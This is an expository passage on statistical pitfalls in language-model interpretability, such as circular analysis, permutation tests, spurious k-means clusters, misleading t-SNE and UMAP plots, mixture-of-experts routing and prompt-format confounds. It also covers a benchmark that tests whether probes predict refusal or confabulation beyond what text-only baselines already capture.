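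*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience study that showed the same problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper repeats the demonstration on its randomised BERT by correlating the sentiment of the film reviews with the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations were significant without a correction, but the authors do not expect them to remain significant with one.

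### Circular analysis

Selecting dimensions can be even more misleading than selecting layers. For example, a researcher might have 100 animal and 100 tool sentences whose hidden states are pure noise in 4,096 independent dimensions. If the researcher keeps the 50 dimensions in which the groups differ most, then computes centroids from half of the sentences and tests them on the other half, the rule would classify roughly 88% of the test sentences correctly. This happens because the researcher split the sentences after choosing the dimensions, so the test sentences had already helped to select dimensions in which they happen to differ.

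Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated it with a method closely related to the nearest-centroid rule. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then averaged the responses to each condition in each half of the scans, and matched each average from one half to the most similar average from the other.

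Both the type of object and the judgement task seemed decodable with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test scans, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect of object type and produced a spurious effect of task.

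Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. At least 57 contained a circular analysis, and another 20 did not give enough detail to tell. The researchers do not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result.

The remedy is to repeat every selection step within each training set, including choosing the layer and dimensions and deciding which outliers to remove. This matters most when data are scarce. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies that used machine learning to identify autistic people and found that studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy. If the reported accuracies reflected real effects, they should not fall as samples grow.

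### The permutation test

A permutation test measures how often chance does as well as the real labels. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, records the result, and does this B times. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as good as the real result) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels are unrelated to the states, the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results, so the test is valid for any B. A larger B allows smaller p-values, with a minimum of 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.001 for 999.

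Each shuffle also has to repeat the selection steps. If the researcher reported the best of 32 layers, each shuffle should contribute the result from its own best layer. The comparison then accounts for the search without assuming that the layers are independent.

If each word appears in 20 sentences, the researcher should also shuffle labels by word, so that all 20 sentences get the same label. Shuffling by sentence would give different labels to sentences containing the same word and make chance results look less variable than they are. With very few words, the test cannot reach statistical significance. For example, there are only ten ways to divide six words into two groups of three, so p cannot be lower than 0.1.

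Parker and colleagues recommend also checking the average result over the shuffles, because an average far from chance reveals a bias in the procedure. For example, leave-one-out accuracy would average well below 50%, and accuracy on the training points well above it. The p-value remains valid in both cases, but if nearly every shuffle reaches 100%, the test cannot detect a real difference.

Like the random-label controls for probes, a permutation test cannot distinguish an effect of the intended variable from an effect of a confound such as word length, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both. If the abstract words in a study are longer than the concrete ones, collecting more words with the same imbalance would only make the p-value smaller.

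## Clusters found without labels, and routing between experts

In all the examples so far, the researcher chose the groups, such as animals and tools. Clustering algorithms divide hidden states into groups without labels, but those groups may not reflect how the model organises meaning. The most common algorithm, k-means, returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the data contain any. Mixture-of-experts models also sort hidden states into groups while they run. These groups affect the output, but their meaning is often unclear.

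### How k-means works

To divide a set of hidden states into k clusters, k-means follows four steps:

1. Choose k starting centroids, for example k of the states at random.
2. Assign every state to its nearest centroid.
3. Replace each centroid with the average of the states assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total squared distance between the states and their centroids, so the algorithm always stops. Where it stops depends on the starting centroids, so researchers usually run it several times and keep the result with the smallest total.

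This procedure does not check for gaps between the clusters. If the states form a single Gaussian cloud and the researcher asks for two clusters, k-means cuts the cloud through the middle. The two centroids are then 1.6 standard deviations apart along the line between them, and with 100 states a t-test would put the difference at about 13 standard errors. Held-out data would not expose this mistake. New states from the same cloud, assigned to the nearest centroid, would form two groups just as far apart, because the cut creates the difference.

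Researchers often choose k with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster (a) with its average distance to the nearest other cluster (b):

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so picking the k with the highest average score always gives at least two clusters. When *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) applied k-means to points simulated from one Gaussian cloud, the score was highest at seven clusters. An angle-based version of k-means gave a plot with better separation, but its silhouette score was about the same as for random data.

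### Tests for real clusters

A better test compares the clusters with those that k-means finds in data with the same overall shape but no real clusters. *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes one such test, called SigClust. The researcher runs k-means with two clusters and computes the cluster index, which is the share of total variance that remains within the clusters. They then fit one Gaussian to the data, draw many simulated datasets from it, and run k-means on each. If the index for the real data is lower than almost all the simulated ones, the split is stronger than a single Gaussian would usually produce.

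The simulated cloud must match the covariance of the data because k-means can remove a much larger share of the variance from a stretched cloud than from a round one. Suppose half of the total variance lies along one direction. Cutting a Gaussian cloud in half across that direction removes 64% of the variance along it, so with plenty of data the cluster index is about 0.68. For a round cloud in 1,000 dimensions, the index is about 0.999. Comparing the stretched cloud with the round one would therefore give what seems to be very strong evidence of clusters, even though neither cloud has any. Hidden states are often this stretched, as the results on anisotropy showed.

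Rejecting the single Gaussian does not prove that clusters exist. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) points out that SigClust is strictly a test of whether the data are Gaussian. According to *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), outliers, skew or a curved shape can also produce a significant result, and such a result does not validate every cluster. If animal words form one tight group in an otherwise continuous cloud, k-means with k = 8 still returns eight clusters, most of them arbitrary. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) offers a partial remedy by simulating from a distribution that has a single peak but need not be Gaussian.

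Researchers also commonly check stability by clustering two random halves of the data separately and seeing whether the same states end up together. Clusters that change between halves are poor evidence of structure. But stable clusters can also come from a featureless cloud. If the cloud is stretched, k-means will cut it across the long axis every time.

*Testing for Unobserved Heterogeneity via k-means Clustering* (2019) proposes forming clusters on one part of the data and testing them on the rest when there are several observations of each item. For hidden states, this could mean clustering words by their average state in half of the sentences, then checking whether the clusters still differ in the other half. If they do, the words really differ, but they may not form separate groups, because words spread evenly along a line would also pass the test.

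### Gaps in t-SNE and UMAP plots

Plots of clusters often come from t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that arrange points in a few dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. Neither method preserves the size of the gaps between groups. In t-SNE, adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, adding 1,000 to each makes the actual distances 31.64 and 31.69. All points are then almost equally far apart, but t-SNE produces the same plot as before.

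UMAP has a similar weakness. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compared UMAP plots of single-cell measurements with plots of an impostor dataset whose points were nearly equidistant. The plots looked much the same, although the clusters were in different positions. t-SNE can also show groups where there are none. In *Tree-SNE* (2020), it produced apparent clumps from random points on a plane.

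Researchers can guard against this by running their tests on the original hidden states. If they want to show a plot, they can apply the same method to a simulated cloud of points with matching covariance and show both results side by side.

### Matched nulls for word embeddings

In *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, Quigley (2026) applied the covariance-matched comparison to static word embeddings. He took 300-dimensional vectors for 2,000 words each from GloVe and Word2Vec, scaled them to length 1, and computed several measures of shape. He then computed the same measures on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance, also scaled to length 1.

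| Measure | GloVe | Matched null | Word2Vec | Matched null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Overlap between neighbourhoods | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Tree-likeness (lower means more tree-like) | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| Links of the most connected word | 257 | 195 | 113 | 83 |

Local dimension estimates how many directions a word's nearest neighbours spread into. It is far lower in the real embeddings than in the nulls, and neighbouring words have far more neighbours in common, so both embeddings have structure that covariance cannot explain. The other two measures are within three standard deviations of their nulls. A featureless cloud of points gives almost the same value as GloVe's 0.095, so that value alone is not evidence that GloVe arranges words in a hierarchy.

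A second comparison tested whether this structure came from the contexts in which words occur. Quigley trained new embeddings on part of Wikipedia and on copies with the words shuffled, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts. With skip-gram, the algorithm behind Word2Vec, the embeddings trained on shuffled text had only 13% of the shortfall in local dimension, so most of it depends on context. But they reproduced 91% of the excess overlap, mainly through a few words that were close to many others. This comparison therefore does not show that the overlap in skip-gram comes from context, even though the overlap was far above the matched null.

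Quigley also looked for clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and can leave points unassigned. Among 20,000 words, it found three clusters in GloVe and seven in Word2Vec, and left about 95% of the words unassigned. Most of the clusters resembled lists from particular kinds of document, such as surnames, cities in news datelines, baseball players and decimal numbers. There was no cluster of animals, colours or emotions. The number of clusters depended heavily on the minimum cluster size. As this rose from 5 to 200, the count for Word2Vec fell from 205 to 0, while the count for GloVe rose from 2 to 14 and then fell to 0. A centroid rule might still separate animals from tools in these embeddings, since it does not need a gap between the groups.

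### How an ill-matched null creates false structure

A null that is rounder than the data can make a featureless cloud look structured. This easily happens with few points, because their covariance matrix then has no variation at all in many directions. Quigley dealt with this by blending the estimated covariance Σ with that of a round cloud, a standard method called shrinkage:

(1 − α) Σ + α (trace(Σ)/d) I

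Here d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how round the result is. Quigley tested this null on stretched but featureless clouds of 50 to 200 points in 300 dimensions. The mismatch alone made neighbourhood overlap appear too high by 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations and local dimension too low by 2.9 to 4.6 standard deviations. His usual threshold for claiming structure is 3 standard deviations.

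This matters for studies of how centroids are arranged, because they usually have few centroids. With 50 k-means centroids from GloVe, the excess overlap was 3.8 standard deviations, which the mismatch between the null and the data could explain by itself. With 737 or more centroids, Quigley could use the covariance without shrinkage, and the excess was at least 40 standard deviations. He checks for a bad match by comparing the effective dimension of the null with that of the data. The sets that needed shrinkage, with up to 400 centroids, failed this check by 6 to 10 standard deviations.

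The study covers only static embeddings, so it provides no direct evidence about hidden states. Its standard deviations come from ten simulated clouds and leave out the variation between samples of words. In one case, two samples of words from the same embedding differed by three of these standard deviations, so results only slightly above the threshold are weak evidence. The problem with small samples should be worse for hidden states, which often have several thousand dimensions.

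### The search for belief geometry

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, a model trained on ordinary text, for simplexes like those found earlier in small transformers. The small transformers had been trained on sequences from a random process with a few hidden conditions. Their states formed a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three conditions. Each corner stood for certainty about one condition, and positions in between stood for the model's probabilities. In Gemma, the corners of a triangle might stand for a passage being in the first, second or third person.

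He used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few active features. He then used a variant of k-means to group features whose directions lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. He fitted simplexes with different numbers of corners to each group and kept the 13 groups with the clearest fit. On a small model with five known components, the same procedure had recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

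Three unrelated features that are active in different contexts would also form a triangle, so a triangle does not by itself show that the model represents a mixture of conditions. The main test was therefore whether a state's position in the simplex predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens better than the best single feature in the group. Of the 13 candidates, 3 passed for states near the corners and 4 passed for states in the interior. Two passed both tests, so 5 passed at least one. Levinson also put random groups of features through the same selection. Only three were selected, and none of them passed either test.

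Levinson calls this contrast the central result, but three null groups are too few to support it. Even if the candidates were no more likely to pass than the null groups, all three passes near the corners would fall among the 13 candidates 51% of the time, and all five groups that passed at least one test would be candidates 29% of the time. The null groups were also larger, which gave the best single feature more chances to win. They had 17, 47 and 51 features, while the candidates had 4 to 26. The p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ for individual candidates do not solve this, because they treat 50 tokens measured on the same texts as independent.

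A candidate could also pass the test without representing a set of beliefs, because a position in a triangle contains two numbers, and any two useful numbers could predict better than one feature. Levinson acknowledges that the candidate with the most consistent advantage may combine several overlapping distinctions, and he describes his findings as preliminary. When he pushed hidden states towards particular corners, the null groups scored about as well as most candidates. The highest-scoring candidate seemed to represent grammatical person. It had passed the test near the corners, but in the interior its position predicted worse than its best single feature. More null groups, matched in size to the candidates, would be an easy improvement.

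### How a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight at a time. In each layer, a router chooses them. The router has one learned vector r_i for each expert and gives it this score for a hidden state h:

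s_i = r_i·h

The experts with the highest scores process the hidden state h, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Like the nearest-centroid rule, the router is linear. If it also subtracted |r_i|²/2 from each expert's score, where r_i is that expert's router vector, it would pick the experts whose vectors are closest to h. But router vectors are learned in training, and a router vector need not be the average of any group of states.

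Similar states must get similar scores. If R is the matrix whose rows are the router vectors, then for any two states h and h′:

|Rh − Rh′| ≤ ‖R‖ |h − h′|

Here ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which R can lengthen a vector. Two nearby states therefore usually go to the same experts, unless some experts' scores are almost tied. But states that go to the same experts can be far apart, because if some direction is orthogonal to every router vector, moving a state any distance along it doesn't change the scores.

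In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) checked this in five models. Pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar router scores, while pairs with dissimilar states could have similar or dissimilar scores. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, those with more similar average states also used more similar experts. On this account, mathematical and web texts use different experts because their hidden states differ. Wang and colleagues describe similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similarity of expert use, but it isn't necessary, because their own plots include pairs with dissimilar states and similar router scores.

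They also show how hard it is to name what an expert does. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions to the same problem by different authors shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no higher than the overlap between two solutions to different problems by the same author. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model read them. The difference appeared only once the model began to write its answer, so an analyst who recorded only the prompts could have concluded that these layers treat the two subjects alike.

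### Router vectors as centroids

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain why a router vector may come to resemble a centroid. When a token with state x goes to expert i, training changes the router vector r_i and each of the expert's input weight vectors by some multiple of x, because the model takes the dot product of each vector with x. Over time, these vectors become weighted sums of the same states. The sums are not exact averages, because their coefficients vary and can be negative.

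This predicts that a state with a high router score should also activate the chosen expert more strongly, and Ahrac and colleagues found this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The experts also use the information along the router's direction. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing that direction from the experts' input while keeping the choice of experts fixed increased the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction.

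Routers can send too many tokens to a few experts, so developers often add a balancing loss that penalises uneven use. This loss changes every router vector on every token, including those of experts the router did not choose. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, identical except that one used a balancing loss and the other adjusted a separate bias for each expert. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

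They take this as a loss of specialisation, but the cosines alone do not show that. Adding one fixed vector to all the router vectors would make them more similar without changing the routing, because every expert's score would change by the same amount. Subtracting the average router vector before computing the cosines would avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that balancing pushes the router to give every expert the same score for whatever component all the states share. The router could still respond to differences between states.

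To test how much of routing is centroid tracking, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a form of k-means that runs during training. Each expert keeps a running average of the states it receives:

c_i ← 0.99 c_i + 0.01 × (average of the latest states sent to expert i)

The router scores each of the 64 experts by the cosine similarity between the expert's centroid and the token's state, plus a bias that favours underused experts. It then sends the token to the six experts with the highest scores. The table compares three models trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

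| Router | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, new web text | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, balancing loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 53% |
| Learned, bias only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 8% |
| k-means centroids | 15.40 | 21.01 | 4% |

The centroid router had the most even load, and its perplexity was only about 3% higher than the best learned router's. The gap was largest on rare words and on tokens that fell between clusters, as expected of a rule based on averages. The experiment covers one model size, and Ahrac and colleagues present it as a test of their explanation rather than a proposal for a practical router.

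The experts and the hidden states developed together with the centroids during training, so they could adapt to whatever groups the router formed. The small loss in perplexity does not mean the clusters existed beforehand. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) cites its authors' earlier finding that five quite different routing designs led to nearly the same perplexity. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that any particular division of the states is the natural one.

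### Centroids that an analyst adds

Centroid routing can also be done outside the network. An analyst clusters the hidden states of a trained model, trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each cluster, and sends each new prompt to the adapter with the nearest centroid. The original model never computed these clusters, so they may not correspond to anything it uses.

In *What the Router Sees Matters*, Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026) examined what such clusters contain. They took 70,000 examples from seven datasets, including medical questions in English and Chinese, general questions in Korean, car manuals, and requests to call a software function in several languages. They averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over each prompt, reduced the averages to 256 dimensions with UMAP, and applied k-means with k = 8.

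Most of the clusters contained a single language, and they followed the source datasets closely. Requests for software functions were grouped more by language than by what the user wanted. The researchers then trained a small network to turn each question's hidden states into a vector close to the vector for its answer. Clusters based on these vectors, taken from the middle layer, mixed languages and prompt formats and were more consistent in topic. For example, they separated travel requests from requests about communication or entertainment. So the same model can appear to organise prompts by language or by purpose, depending on how the analyst summarises its states.

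Yet the choice of summary barely affected the system's accuracy. With adapters in every layer, average accuracy was 0.65 or 0.66 for both kinds of cluster, and 0.66 with one adapter for each original dataset. It was 0.63 with a single adapter for all the data and 0.44 with no adapters. A centroid router can work well even if its groups follow language and format, so its accuracy isn't evidence of what the groups mean. A comparison with eight adapters trained on random groups of prompts would show whether the clusters helped at all.

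The study used one model and one value of k, and the clusters may partly reflect distortions from UMAP. But it applied the same UMAP and k-means steps to every summary, so these steps are unlikely to explain the contrast between language and topic.

### What the experts' groups mean

A router inside the network groups tokens by deciding which experts process them, so its groups affect the computation by design, but they need not match human concepts. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue that single experts usually respond to unrelated things, while the sequence of experts that a token visits across layers has a readable meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same top expert in each of nine middle layers formed groups such as words for "overseas" in English and Chinese, or brand names including Adidas and McDonald. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed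 different paths in Python code, before lists and in clock times.

Some of this coherence is expected. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so tokens that follow exactly the same path were very similar at all nine layers in the features that affect routing. A more informative analysis splits each hidden state into the part that affects router scores and the part that cannot. Ye and colleagues ran k-means with 32 clusters on each part and on the full state, then grouped tokens that stayed together through all nine layers. They counted the different tokens among ten examples from each group.

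| Clustered vectors | Different tokens per ten examples |
|---|---|
| Part the router cannot read | 1.1 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |
| Part the router reads | 4.3 |

An automated rater judged at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three cases, but the groups from full hidden states consisted almost entirely of the same token repeated. Finding that most clusters of hidden states "make sense" may therefore show little more than that they contain repeated words. Only the part of the state that the router uses produced groups of different words with a shared function. That part has at most 32 dimensions, so clustering a random 32-dimensional part of the state would help test whether discarding detail is enough to produce such groups.

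Ternovtsii and Bilak found some readable single experts in much smaller models, with 76 to 84 million parameters. Their router places each state in a 64-dimensional space and picks, from the 1,024 experts in a layer, the four whose learned centroids have the highest cosine similarity with it. Each expert adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state, so the researchers could list the words it makes more likely. About 15% of the 8,192 experts had one clear meaning, such as European capitals or words for "before" and "after". Another 65% were mixed to some degree, and 12% mainly handled very common tokens and formatting fragments.

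The router separated grammatical words from content words in every layer, even when Ternovtsii and Bilak compared words of similar frequency. They controlled for frequency because grammatical words such as "the" and "were" are also the most common, which could explain some of this grouping.

They also blocked single experts. Blocking one that favoured place names reduced the probability of those words by 23%, and blocking one that favoured time words reduced the probability of those by 34%. Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control because only four of 1,024 experts were active, so a random one was probably not in use. Blocking a different active expert would be a fairer comparison.

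In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested whether the readable paths in Qwen3-30B-A3B have the effects that their meanings suggest. They raised the router scores of chosen experts without directly changing the hidden states. When they sent a colon in Python code along the path for clock times, the share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. The path for religion, which they built from Chinese words so that it could not simply repeat English ones, had a smaller effect. It raised the probability of English religious words to seven times the level for a random path, but the probability was still under 1% and the generated text hardly changed.

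Of the nine concepts tested, only religion and money had strong effects. Law had a weak one, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Promoting the path for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. The method gave the promoted expert far more weight than usual, about 0.96 instead of 0.42. At close to the normal weight, the experts for religion still more than tripled the probability of religious words, while random experts did not raise it. The choice of expert therefore matters, but the model does not always express a concept through the path built from that concept's own words.

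## Wording, topic and prompt format as confounds

Held-out data and permutation tests guard against chance differences, but not against real differences that come from something other than the label, often the wording, topic or format of the texts.

### How labels travel with wording

Abstract English nouns tend to be longer than concrete ones, and many share endings such as "-tion" and "-ity". Longer and rarer words usually take more tokens, so the last token is often only a fragment of the word. Abstract and concrete nouns also come up in different topics. Researchers add another difference when they write a prompt to suit each kind, because "the debate over censorship" sounds more natural than "the debate over granite".

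All of these differences end up in the class-mean direction. As a simplification, suppose each hidden state is the sum of a vector t for the prompt template, a vector w for the word, and noise that averages out. If the abstract words all appear in template 1 and the concrete words in template 2, the difference between the centroids is:

c_abstract − c_concrete = (t₁ − t₂) + (average w of abstract words − average w of concrete words)

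Adding words to each group shrinks the word part of the difference between the centroids, but not the template part. Suppose the word vectors have total variance V and do not differ systematically between the groups. The word part then has an expected squared length of V/5 with ten words per group and V/500 with 1,000. Testing on new words does not reveal the problem if the researcher puts them in the same two templates.

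*Learning to Read Out* (2026) illustrates how many surface properties need checking. It probed the output vectors of Pythia-160M for categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, at 32 stages of training. For comparison, it trained a probe on metadata alone: each token's frequency, length in characters, type (such as lowercase or digits), whether it begins with a space, and the length of its vector. It also replaced each category with random tokens matched on the same properties. It used only 20 random draws per category, so with many categories, a few would beat all 20 draws by chance.

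These confounds are a particular concern in small models. A model with little capacity improves its predictions most by tracking simple features, such as which token came last, how common that token is and what kind of sentence it is in. In the binary-digit experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy property dominated the layout of the hidden states even though the network had also learned the hard one. A small model may not have learned the hard property at all, and a probe could then find only surface properties. This is only a tendency, and models of similar size can differ a lot.

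### An abstract–concrete axis in two small models

An independent researcher reported several of these problems in a series of three exploratory posts. The series began by testing whether GPT-2 treats political controversy differently from other controversy, using 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". There were five prompts each on politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete topics. The raw cosines between last-token states were too high to be informative. After mean-centring, the last-layer states seemed to group by abstract-social versus concrete-physical topic rather than by controversy. However, the researcher noticed this axis only after seeing the results, and the prompts also differed in token count, mostly between three and five. The finding was therefore a hypothesis to test on new data.

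The next post tested it on Gemma 3 270M, with ten abstract and ten concrete words. It used a sparse autoencoder to break each hidden state down into a few active features out of about 16,000. To compare the two sides, the researcher computed the Jaccard overlap:

(features active on both sides) / (features active on at least one side)

An overlap of 0 means the two sides share no active features, and 1 means they activate exactly the same ones. At layer 15, the overlap between abstract and concrete prompts was 0.102. It was 0.28 to 0.29 for positive versus negative and animate versus inanimate prompts, axes the researcher considered weak.

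However, the abstract and concrete prompts used different templates. Typical examples were "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" for abstract and "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is" for concrete. The features that distinguished the abstract prompts included qualification and problems, while those that distinguished the concrete prompts included composition and geology. "Qualification" fits the phrase "a nuance of the debate", and "composition" fits "molecules that makes up", so some of these features may have come from the templates rather than the words inserted into them.

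After a reader suggested varying the prompts, the researcher repeated the test with the same 20 words in other settings. Four new frames used the same wording for both sides: "Limestone is", "Describe limestone:", "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone". The researcher also tested each word alone, and tested the words in a total of about 280 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Input | Jaccard overlap |
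|---|---|
| Original templates, different for each side | 0.059 |
| Average of all five frames | 0.169 |
| Word alone | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The average of 0.169 includes the original templates, so the four shared frames alone average about 0.20, more than three times the overlap of 0.059 with the original, separate templates. The researcher concludes that the original design amplified the separation but did not create it, which seems right for these 20 words. The researcher does not explain why the original templates gave 0.059 this time instead of 0.102, although the wording of the concrete template had changed slightly.

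The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret. Its overlap of 0.325 exceeds the 0.28 to 0.29 that the researcher had earlier called weak. The researcher argues that the axis is still there because 0.325 is well below 0.5, but 0.5 is not the overlap expected by chance, which depends heavily on the number of texts. Suppose each feature fires at random in 2% of texts and counts as active for a side if any text on that side activates it. The expected overlap is then about 0.10 with ten texts per side and about 0.89 with 140, even though the sides do not differ. Real features vary in how often they fire, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that overlaps from 20 prompts and from 280 sentences are not comparable. The Wikipedia sentences therefore neither confirm nor refute the axis. Shuffling the labels of the 20 words within each setting would provide the missing baseline.

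The researcher also looked for robust features, defined as those at least twice as active on one side as on the other in at least four of the five frames, and found 57 on the concrete side and 18 on the abstract side. The researcher estimated that about 30% of them were artefacts of the word list. One fired for the letter m, probably because several of the concrete words contain it. Varying the frame cannot remove such features because the words stay the same. All 75 robust features were also active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences, but the researcher did not check whether they still favoured the same side.

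Even the remaining features may reflect topic. The abstract words included immigration policy, censorship, governance, privacy and inequality, and the concrete ones included limestone, volcano, blood, granite and atmosphere, so the list contrasts politics with natural science about as well as it contrasts abstract with concrete. Adding abstract scientific words, such as "entropy", and concrete political ones, such as "passport", would help separate the two explanations.

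### When the label and the dataset coincide

The same problem affects larger models when each group comes from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means working out the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a plot showed three clean clusters. But labelling the questions by source dataset gives the same three groups, so a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. The benchmarks also differed in format, as one offered two answer options per question and the others offered four.

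The researchers then used regression to remove whatever the source, the number of options and the response length could predict about the hidden states. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the hidden states did represent reasoning type. Removing everything linked to the source gives all three groups nearly the same mean, and *LEACE* proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant when the means are equal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the length.

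Their study shows that the original 100% is not evidence of separate reasoning modes, though the model may still have them. Regression can separate a label from a confound only if the confound varies within each label, for example if one dataset contains several types of reasoning.

### ConfabQA and text-only baselines

Researchers can test whether surface features of the text explain a result by comparing it with the result from a classifier given only the text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a benchmark around this comparison. When a small model cannot answer a question correctly, it may refuse or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). Kazei tested whether the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, predicts which will happen.

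The benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff, 153 concern obscure facts from before it, and 488 concern later events. Each domain includes all three kinds. The obscure questions add old facts that the model is likely to get wrong. The standard comparison of facts from before and after the cutoff lacks these, so a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting whether a question mentions a recent year. When Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, it marked 235 as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals.

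At each layer, Kazei reduced the states to 16 dimensions and trained a logistic probe. He compared the best layer with the strongest of four baselines that had no access to the hidden states:

- **Words:** a classifier on the words and word pairs in the question, with less weight on common ones (a standard method called TF-IDF).
- **Numeric features:** counts of characters, words, capitals, digits and commas, whether the question ends in a question mark, and any year it mentions.
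- **Domain:** the numeric features plus the subject area.
- **Category:** all of these plus whether the question is well known, obscure or recent.

The last two baselines use labels from the benchmark as well as the text, so they are more demanding than a plain text classifier. For refusal against confabulation, the word-based baseline was the strongest in all three models.

| Model | Text baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
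|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |

The margins for Qwen and Gemma are good evidence that their states contain information about the coming refusal that simple text features miss. All of Qwen's refusals were for questions about recent events, but the margin was even larger, at 9.6 points, when Kazei used only those questions. Llama's margin is within the variation between test folds. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, so the text alone already predicted refusal very well.

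The probe may detect only that the model is about to open with a stock phrase. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with one, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe reads the state from which the model generates its first word. Kazei interprets the direction as a commitment to that opening, not as a general representation of what the model does and doesn't know.

For correctness, the text baselines removed most of Qwen's apparent signal.

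| Questions | Most common label | Strongest baseline | Probe | Margin over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Obscure | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe scores 32 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but only 3 points higher than the strongest baseline, which is less than the variation between folds. Repeated sampling with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers left a small positive margin across all questions, but the margins within the two subsets were consistent with zero. Qwen may still represent something about its own accuracy, because it could estimate a question's difficulty from the same cues as the baseline, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything more.

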